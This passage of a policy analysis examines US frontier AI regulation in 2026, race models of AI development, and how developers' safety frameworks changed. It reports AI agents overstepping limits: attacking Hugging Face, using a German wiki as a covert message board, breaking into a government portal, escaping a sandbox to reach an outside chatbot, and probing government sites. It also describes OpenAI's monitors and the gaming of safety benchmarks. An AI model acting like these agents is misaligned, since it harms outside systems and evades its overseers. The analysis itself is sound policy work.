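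These studies support the light-touch camp's fears about approval regimes and about rules that apply to every small firm. They are much less relevant to a law that makes a handful of very large companies publish documents. Thierer told Congress that regulation had "devastated" Europe's digital economy, but he cites only two newspaper articles to support this. Europe's technology companies also have less venture capital and a more divided home market than American ones, so comparing the two continents can't isolate the effect of regulation.

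### Power over releases

In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries more about political power than about cost. He argues that if a developer can't earn money from a model until officials approve it, officials can demand almost anything in return. They might first ask for safeguards against cyberattacks, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

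Loesel's example is China, where the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI services in 2023. He says that officials designed this as a light requirement, but that they later withheld approval until a model met their standards of safety and ideology.

The example is a problem for supporters of disclosure laws as well as licensing, because the Chinese system began with registration. But American courts and legislatures make a similar shift from registration to approval harder, and California's SB 53 does not require official approval.

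Loesel proposed instead that developers keep voluntarily giving CAISI early access to their models. But less than two months after he wrote, developers faced the kind of pressure he feared in the GPT-5.6 episode, even though officials had no licensing statute.

### The split after June 2026

In March 2026, advocates of light-touch regulation largely supported the White House. The libertarian Cato Institute described Trump's legislative framework as a light-touch approach that would let innovation flourish. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) found the framework thin on detail but praised its focus on "harms rather than speculative risks". That support began to weaken in May, when Lyons and Loesel attacked the administration's reported plan to vet models before release.

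Executive Order 14409 further divided supporters of light-touch regulation. David Sacks, who had resisted earlier versions, defended the final order, arguing that a 30-day review would not delay releases and that the order ruled out licensing. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called it a mistake and a step toward licensing, and asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. Neil Chilson thought the order might improve on the existing informal pressure, but objected that it set no deadline for deciding whether a model was covered. Samuel Hammond, Ball's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, welcomed the order but wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to run the tests.

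The dispute then shifted from wording to actual releases, with the export controls on Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6. RANE, a risk intelligence company, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

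The two sides of the split had always wanted different things. Some mainly wanted few obstacles for American companies, and could accept wide discretion for an administration they trusted. Others distrusted official discretion whoever held it. This second group and the left-leaning Center for American Progress now both object to secret control over releases without authority from Congress. Opponents of Trump's controls don't necessarily oppose all regulation. Ball, for example, favours a federal statute on frontier developers that would override state law.

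### Waiting for harm

Lyons wants companies to police themselves and courts to deal with harm after it happens. Lawsuits would show which abilities and design choices cause injuries, and industry standards would grow out of the results. Thierer adds that states already have consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws that apply to AI. This approach is reasonable for most everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving bad financial advice, because the injury is limited, someone can prove it, and the company can pay.

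Catastrophes don't meet these conditions. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic is one of the richest frontier developers, with $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully. If its model helped someone start a comparable epidemic, that money would cover less than 1% of the damage, and no payment could compensate the dead. A company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. The usual remedy is rules that apply before any harm occurs, as with nuclear power plants.

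Market pressure also works less well when the people harmed by an AI system are not its customers. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has admitted since the attack on Hugging Face that its agents also took over a German wiki to use as a covert message board and broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal. The operators of the wiki and the portal could not have avoided this by choosing a safer AI supplier.

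Competition can also discourage developers from slowing down alone, because a company that does may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. Even a cautious chief executive therefore has reason to want a rule that binds everyone. LawAI reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower frontier development within a few days of each other. Such calls can be self-serving, because a pause suits whoever is ahead, but these came from companies in different positions.

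Developers know much more about their models than anyone else. Lyons thinks this makes them the best people to manage the risk. Supporters of binding rules think it is why developers must share what they know, since customers, insurers and courts can't respond to dangers they never hear about. Both points are sound, and a disclosure law accommodates them by letting developers choose their safeguards but requiring them to disclose those choices.

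Supporters of light-touch regulation can fairly reply that binding rules also fail, as SB 53 did in the case of the Hugging Face attack. But legislators can fix that failure by rewriting the law's narrow definition, and relying on lawsuits does not solve the problem of harm that is irreversible and uninsurable.

### The competition with China

Thierer told Congress that a patchwork of state rules would amount to "shooting ourselves in the foot" as the race with China begins. How much a delay would matter depends on the size of the American lead, and the estimates vary:

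- Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.
- CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports.
- Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

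Most of the evidence on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, fits an American lead over China of roughly four to eight months, though the lead may be smaller for ordinary office work than for hacking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up" (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap*). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking at a 40% lower cost. But Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model, and a joint British and American government evaluation found Kimi K3 well behind the American frontier in cyber capabilities.

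A month's delay is substantial when the lead is that short. But if every American model reached the public a month late, the public lead would shrink by only one month in total, provided developers could keep using new models in their own research. The secret federal framework reportedly restricts employees' access during the review, which could slow that research and make the loss larger.

Early release can also help China. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. A competitor can't easily distill a model without access to it, so some delays might protect the US lead.

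Competition with China is a very weak argument against transparency rules. A developer can publish a safety report on the day it releases a model, and a few thousand hours of paperwork won't decide a contest between companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with US companies under heavier rules than California's, including security assessments they must pass before offering models to the public in China.

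### The talks of autumn 2026

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

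The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

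Neither government has promised to slow its developers down, so people can still argue that China would exploit an American delay. But the chip restrictions suggest that Washington can protect its lead without regulating its own companies lightly. The talks also weaken the argument that competition rules out agreement on safety. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

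The incident channel even gives Washington a new reason to pass a reporting law. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, US officials could warn Beijing promptly only if they knew about the break-in, and no federal statute requires the developer to tell them.

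## Why would federal policy change a release decision?

Light-touch regulation works only if developers have good reasons of their own to be careful. A simple calculation shows roughly how strong those reasons are and how much a federal sanction would add to them.

### A rule for holding back a model

Suppose a developer has a model ready for release and could spend another month making it safer. A developer that cared only about money would wait if

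Δp·h·H + q·S ≥ D

- Δp is how much the extra work lowers the chance of a serious harm.
- H is the cost of that harm to everyone.
- h is the share of the cost that the developer would bear, through lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation.
- q is how much the extra work lowers the chance of a government sanction.
- S is what the sanction would cost the developer.
- D is what the delay costs the developer.

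Suppose a delay would cost a developer $200 million and lower the chance of a $50 billion disaster by half a percentage point. If the developer would bear 10% of the damage, its expected saving from the delay is 0.5% × 10% × $50 billion, or $25 million. That is less than the delay would cost, so without a sanction it would release the model. (The figures in this and the other worked examples below are imaginary.)

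| Sanction | Own harm avoided | Sanction avoided | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25m | $0 | $25m | Release |
| $1m fine, q = 0.5 | $25m | $0.5m | $25.5m | Release |
| Forced withdrawal costing $600m, q = 0.3 | $25m | $180m | $205m | Delay |

Delaying the release would save society an expected $250 million in total, which is more than the delay would cost the developer, so waiting would probably be worth it for society. But 90% of the saving would go to people other than the developer. The fine would have to be $350 million to make the developer wait, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

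The threat of withdrawal is barely enough to make the developer delay. If it thought the extra month would lower the chance of withdrawal by 25 percentage points instead of 30, the delay would be worth $175 million to it, and it would release immediately. A company that can't read the government's criteria has to guess this reduction, so two developers under the same policy could reasonably make opposite choices. A sanction can also be too strong. If withdrawal cost $3 billion, the developer would accept a delay costing up to $925 million to prevent an expected harm of $250 million.

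The rule leaves out the revenue that safety can bring in. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider can charge business customers more for a safer model because errors cost those customers money. That would reduce how much the provider loses by delaying a release. But the analysis covers ordinary errors and excludes catastrophes.

The rule also applies only to release. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who pointed out that the government's limits slowed the release of models but not their development. A sanction on release therefore does little to reduce the risks of internal use.

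Anyone can explain a surprising release afterwards by changing the guess for h or H, so this rule can be tested only if those guesses stay fixed while policy changes. If a large increase in expected sanctions then had no effect on release dates or safety work, that would count against the rule.

### Clearance without safety

In the withdrawal example, the chance of a sanction fell because the model became safer. Suppose instead that officials decide mainly on whether they like dealing with the company. For $20 million, the developer can brief them often, hire people they trust and drop a product they dislike. This lowers the chance of withdrawal by the same 30 percentage points and so reduces the developer's expected losses by $180 million. The extra month of safety work would now save it only the original $25 million, so it releases the model on time without making it safer.

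This can happen even when officials act in good faith. A benchmark that measures only hacking gives a company no credit for reducing other dangers. Companies might also train models to do well on the benchmark without making them safer. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that laboratories could try to "game" benchmarks (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

Unclear criteria, which the Cato Institute criticised after the June export controls, make the problem worse. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes developers negotiating with many agencies that are sometimes at odds, so a company may have to meet conflicting demands. Neil Chilson, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, argues that arbitrary, informal restrictions favour the well-connected and can be worse than formal ones.

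Companies and interest groups could also influence a formal regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulators tend to defer to companies that know more than they do, and that a single powerful regulator gives every interest group a place to lobby. For example, professional bodies might demand that a licensed human review any AI work that competes with their members. Published criteria would limit this influence, though lobbyists could still try to shape the criteria.

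Cooperating with officials can still improve safety, because they may find a danger the developer missed. A sanction improves safety more when officials' decisions closely follow the risks they find.

### The race model

People may also respond more to their rivals than to the risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race over at least five rounds. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but raised their chance of a setback after winning or tying the race.

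In an experiment, 338 people played a game in which they could choose unsafe development. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often they chose it. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also tended to make it more likely. The findings about opponents came from exploratory analysis, and people playing a game are a poor proxy for companies with boards and lawyers. But the findings suggest that a policy aimed at what one developer stands to lose could miss much of what drives its decision.

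*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

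Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

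If this is more than 1, they choose full safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80% risk. If losing mattered half as much to the five teams, the risk would fall to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In this example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when two teams know both their own capability and their rival's, because a leader with a close rival has a strong reason to cut safety.

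The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose a law requires all five teams to use a safety level of 0.9. Every team's score falls by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and each team still has a one-in-five chance of winning. The risk of disaster drops from 80% to 10%, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.04 to 0.18. All five would vote for the law, but it would need inspections and penalties because each team could still gain by secretly breaking it. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's expected payoff by about 0.009 through better odds of winning and lower it by about 0.002 through added risk.

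A requirement that applies to every developer lowers D, the cost of delay in the decision rule. If $150 million of a developer's $200 million cost of delay is business lost to competitors, a rule that delays everyone reduces that cost to $50 million. An expected sanction of $25 million, rather than $175 million, would then be enough to make the developer wait.

Competition can also shrink Δp, because one company's delay may barely reduce the chance of a disaster if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case in which every player suffers the same catastrophe, so its size doesn't affect any player's decision and they all deploy as if the risk did not exist.

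The race model assumes that safety always slows a team down and that the race has one winner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. Frontier development has so far looked more like a continuing contest in which several companies trade the lead. It would count against the model if developers with close rivals spent as large a share of their budgets on safety as developers with a comfortable lead. So would evidence that safety work helps a company release models sooner.

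### When restraint pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote about the same problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while working at OpenAI. They argued that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but that regulation, lawsuits and customers keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by making them bear more of the cost of an unsafe product.

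Responsible AI development can be seen as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but each expects to gain by rushing. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 10 if both are careful and 4 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 12 and the careful one gets nothing. Rushing is then the better choice whatever the other developer does. With a penalty of 3 for rushing, being careful is better if the other developer is more than 50% likely to be careful too. With a penalty of 5, being careful is better whatever the other developer does.

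A smaller penalty can be enough if developers trust each other. Askell and colleagues list four other conditions that encourage developers to be careful: large gains when everyone is careful, small losses for a company whose restraint others don't match, small gains from cheating, and large losses when everyone cheats. Government testing could build trust by showing each company that its competitors had passed the same checks.

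All this assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues accept that it may not be, since a company that enters later can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In the model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), companies may release too early to gain an advantage, or hold back too long so that a rival discovers the dangers first. A policy that simply rewarded delay would make the second problem worse.

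### Newer models of the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares a common rule with restraint by one company. Gan estimates that three racing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on capability research, this would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. If only one company followed the limit, the chance would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common limit.

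Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026 and concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it requires safety checks but does not limit speed. Even if every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, partly because the companies would race faster.

These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from an outside group's worked example. The common limit is also drastic, cutting capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%. With a starting risk of 25%, the limit still lowers the risk to about 4%. The advantage of a common rule over one company's restraint is more believable than the exact figures.

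*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies would slow down without government intervention. In its model, safety improves at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading AI gets ahead of safety. A disaster would end both companies' profits. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome and they hold back. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

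Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their internal models, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This contradicts the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's newer model lets companies respond to what they see. Real developers release several models a year, so the newer model's assumption seems more realistic. Its result supports requiring developers to disclose which models they are using internally.

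Market structure also matters. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race to artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Above a certain market size, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. The paper also finds that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed, which is a problem for a government that wants both safer models and more competition.

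*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers a developer whose model other companies adapt for particular uses. A weak safety rule that applies only to the adapters can make the final product less safe, because the developer can neglect safety and leave the adapters to meet the standard. Suitable rules for both the developer and the adapters can improve safety and leave both better off. If Congress removed state duties on developers and left only rules on how businesses use AI, it could create the same problem as a weak rule on adapters alone. The argument is stronger for bad medical advice, which an adapter can test for, than for a model that escapes before any adapter receives it.

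Developers may be cautious about some releases even without federal pressure. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) concludes that a developer does best by giving a model to defenders before the public, because security depends on the gap between defenders' and attackers' abilities. The estimates of those abilities are weak evidence because they come from a panel of language models, but the result is still a reason not to attribute every staged release to the government.

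| Model | Important assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of a large prize | Companies slow their research after an accord that doesn't limit speed |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Companies can see and respond to each other's progress | Companies race just as hard after they start disclosing internal models |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed and safety compete for the same limited resources | Safety's share of spending rises as more companies enter |
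| Choi and colleagues | Companies can learn from a rival's release | Followers don't change their plans after a rival's model causes harm |
| Laufer and colleagues | Adapters can make up for a developer's neglect of safety | Developers do as much safety work when only adapters face a rule |

### Self-regulation under threat

A law can change companies' behaviour before it passes. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that because campaigning for a law is expensive, companies can prevent one by voluntarily doing enough that the campaign no longer seems worthwhile. As evidence, the paper reports that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, increased.

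The harder a strict law is to pass, the less companies have to offer voluntarily to prevent a campaign for it. Suppose the law would be worth 30 to the public and a campaign would cost 10. If companies adopt voluntary measures worth 21, the law would add only 9, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 21, slightly more than the 20 it would have had after campaigning and winning. But if the campaign would cost 25, voluntary measures worth 6 are enough to prevent it.

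Voluntary measures can also weaken a law that does pass, because legislators see a smaller problem and have a ready-made text to copy. California made developers' safety frameworks binding but let the developers decide most of what was in them. Gan points out that if Congress turned the September accord's safety checks into law, each company could still choose its own speed. But a law based on existing practice is easier to pass and cheaper to follow.

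If this theory is right, blocking state laws without replacing them would give developers less reason to restrain themselves voluntarily. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests, more pessimistically, that governments may use voluntary agreements as weak substitutes when political opposition rules out stronger policy. The accord fits that description fairly well, since Trump has praised self-regulation and Congress has passed no frontier AI law.

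Self-regulation seems to work better when a government agency can punish failure. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's own inspection body with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the chemical industry. The nuclear body has the better reputation, possibly because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor its work and impose sanctions.

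Companies may have other motives for voluntary restraint. Innes and Sam (2008) list several from research on pollution, including facing fewer inspections, reducing the risk of lawsuits and boycotts, and encouraging stricter standards that raise competitors' costs. A developer's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of its motives.

If developers strengthened their voluntary commitments as a law became less likely, that would count against the theory that they regulate themselves to avoid legislation. Weaker commitments would support the theory, but not conclusively, because tougher competition could have the same effect.

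## What have developers done as federal policy shifted?

Frontier developers made their first joint safety promises in 2023, while Biden's officials were preparing to regulate them. After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, several developers weakened their written promises, as we would expect if federal pressure were the main reason for their caution. But in 2026 developers also held back models and stopped training runs when no law required it. For each major change, the table gives the cause that best fits the evidence.

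| Date | Federal policy at the time | What developers did | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House negotiates voluntary commitments | Seven companies promise testing and public reports | Federal policy |
| February 2025 | Trump has revoked Biden's order | Meta and xAI publish their first safety frameworks | A promise made at a summit in Seoul |
| April 2025 | No federal reporting duty | OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a risky model | Competition |
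| February 2026 | Pentagon threatens Anthropic over contract terms | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Competition |
| April 2026 | No federal review of new models | Anthropic limits access to Mythos | Company's own judgment |
| May 2026 | No federal duty to publish a framework | OpenAI publishes a framework written for regulators | California and EU law |
| June 2026 | Export controls and an informal request | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5, and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | Federal policy |
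| August and September 2026 | Voluntary review; Trump rejects a slowdown | OpenAI pauses training twice | Company's own judgment, after accidents |
| December 2026 | Voluntary accord; NSA urges new encryption | Anthropic and OpenAI withhold cryptographic findings | Company's own judgment, in consultation with officials |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included testing models before release, guarding unreleased weights and reporting publicly on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. Biden's staff had negotiated the text, and an executive order was already on the way, so federal policy best explains these commitments.

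Federal policy explains less of why developers then adopted safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In October, OpenAI (2023) described its plans for a framework in a progress report for a British government summit. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before a third summit in Paris in February 2025.

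*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on the 2023 promises, using only information the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but never says publicly how it does so would score zero, so these scores measure disclosure better than security.

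### Frameworks that depend on competitors

Meta published its first safety framework two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and xAI published a draft the same month. The deadline tied to the Paris AI summit explains the timing better than federal policy does. But around the same time, developers began to make their safety commitments depend on what competitors did.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause.

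The clause has some logic, since one company's restraint prevents little harm once a rival has released an equally dangerous model. But several companies could reason this way in turn, each lowering its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

Google DeepMind had added a similar condition in February 2025. It warned that its measures would protect society only if other relevant developers took similar ones, and that its own adoption of them might depend on this. The test in Meta's framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matched a competitor's dangerous model might pass. Competition best explains the OpenAI, Google and Meta clauses, because each depends on what others have done.

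xAI's framework had a different weakness. The company missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final version and published it in August. Under that version, a model was honest enough to deploy if it lied in fewer than half the cases on a benchmark of honesty. A numerical limit is easy to check, but this one was so loose that passing it meant little.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic retreated the furthest. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, the company would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

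Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and adds a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, which means it would have no duty to stop if it believed a competitor was ahead.

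In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the revision defends giving up the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and argues that some old requirements had distorted its safety work. That is plausible, because a company forced to meet an outdated requirement may neglect a more useful one. But outsiders lost a promise they could check, and a roadmap is easier to revise than a commitment to stop.

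The employee who led the revision had been pushing for it for about a year, since before two government actions that could look like its cause. Newsom later signed SB 53, which made frameworks enforceable and took effect less than eight weeks before the revision, and Hegseth delivered his ultimatum to Anthropic on the same day as the revision.

Competition better explains why Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also complained of an anti-regulatory political climate. The lack of a federal rule binding every developer probably contributed, because such a rule would have removed much of the reason for the change. By 8 July Anthropic was on *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), so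 anyone checking its conduct has to know which version applied on the day.

### A framework written for regulators

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the clearest case of law changing what a developer publishes. OpenAI (2026) introduced it on 28 May to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

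The framework's contents suggest that European law influenced it as well as Californian law. It covers "harmful manipulation", which is one of the main risks in the EU's code but is not mentioned in California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI had removed a related risk, persuasion, from those tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, a year before it wrote this document for regulators.

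OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also relies on the computation thresholds in the law, while its older *Preparedness Framework* does not. OpenAI kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond its legal duties. The new document is good evidence that law changed what OpenAI discloses, but weaker evidence that law changed how the company trains or releases models.

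### Late reports and low grades

Companies were also slow to publish test results in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a safety report about six weeks later.

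No federal rule prohibited any of this under Biden or Trump. Competition probably explains the delays, since companies were releasing models every few months and a safety report takes time to write. The 2023 commitments were supposed to prevent such gaps, but they let each company decide which releases were significant enough to count. SB 53 has since removed most of that discretion.

The frameworks also had large gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and govern the process. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most companies had not set numerical limits on acceptable risk or named the capabilities that would make them pause.

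The researchers chose the weights, so other graders might rank the companies differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 covered conduct as well as promises. An expert panel graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. None scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation and the grades depend on the panel's judgment, so small differences between them mean little.

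Anthropic and xAI both worked under Trump's rules in 2025 but received very different grades. Federal policy may have lowered or raised every company's standards, but it can't explain the difference between their grades.

### The limited release of Mythos

When Anthropic announced its limited release of Mythos on 7 April 2026, it offered the selected organisations up to $100 million in free usage to find and fix flaws in important software. The model had already found several, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

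Federal policy doesn't explain the decision well. Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. No federal review of new models existed, so Anthropic could have sold Mythos to everyone. It said it chose not to because attackers would also be able to use the model and defenders needed time to repair their systems. Anthropic probably also had a lot to lose from a major attack, because victims could have traced it to a model whose dangers the company had just described.

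Anthropic also had commercial reasons for a small launch. A very capable model uses a lot of scarce computing power, competitors find it harder to copy a model they can't use, and a reputation for dangerous ability attracts customers. These motives don't rule out a concern for safety. Two months later, the company released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, which is consistent with its claim that it had been waiting for such safeguards.

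In this case the developer mostly influenced the government. Mythos alarmed members of Congress and officials, and Executive Order 14409 followed in June. Developers were staging their releases in the summer of 2026, but the order did not start that practice, because Anthropic had begun it earlier.

### OpenAI's pauses

After an accident in July in which its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped research runs that let frontier models execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had also hacked four other services.

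On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that the Astra model might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

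The Preparedness Framework already addressed the second problem by requiring safeguards for a Critical model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI wrote that clause before SB 53 became law, so the requirement came from the company's own judgment. SB 53 made the promise enforceable, but its fines are small compared with the cost of stopping a frontier training run.

OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". It tightened the isolation of research systems and expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing power used by the monitored activity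 by about 20%.

Still, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public and had to reassure investors as well as governments. A visible pause may have helped reassure them, but a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to keep its largest training run on hold.

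In a new failure on 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the system that translates web addresses. It used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

OpenAI's monitors detected the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run, five times the limit it had described in August for the most serious alerts. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

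*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports two other incidents involving the company's agents. In one, they found developer keys for Education Department data. In the other, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being told to. Neither incident appeared to expose non-public information.

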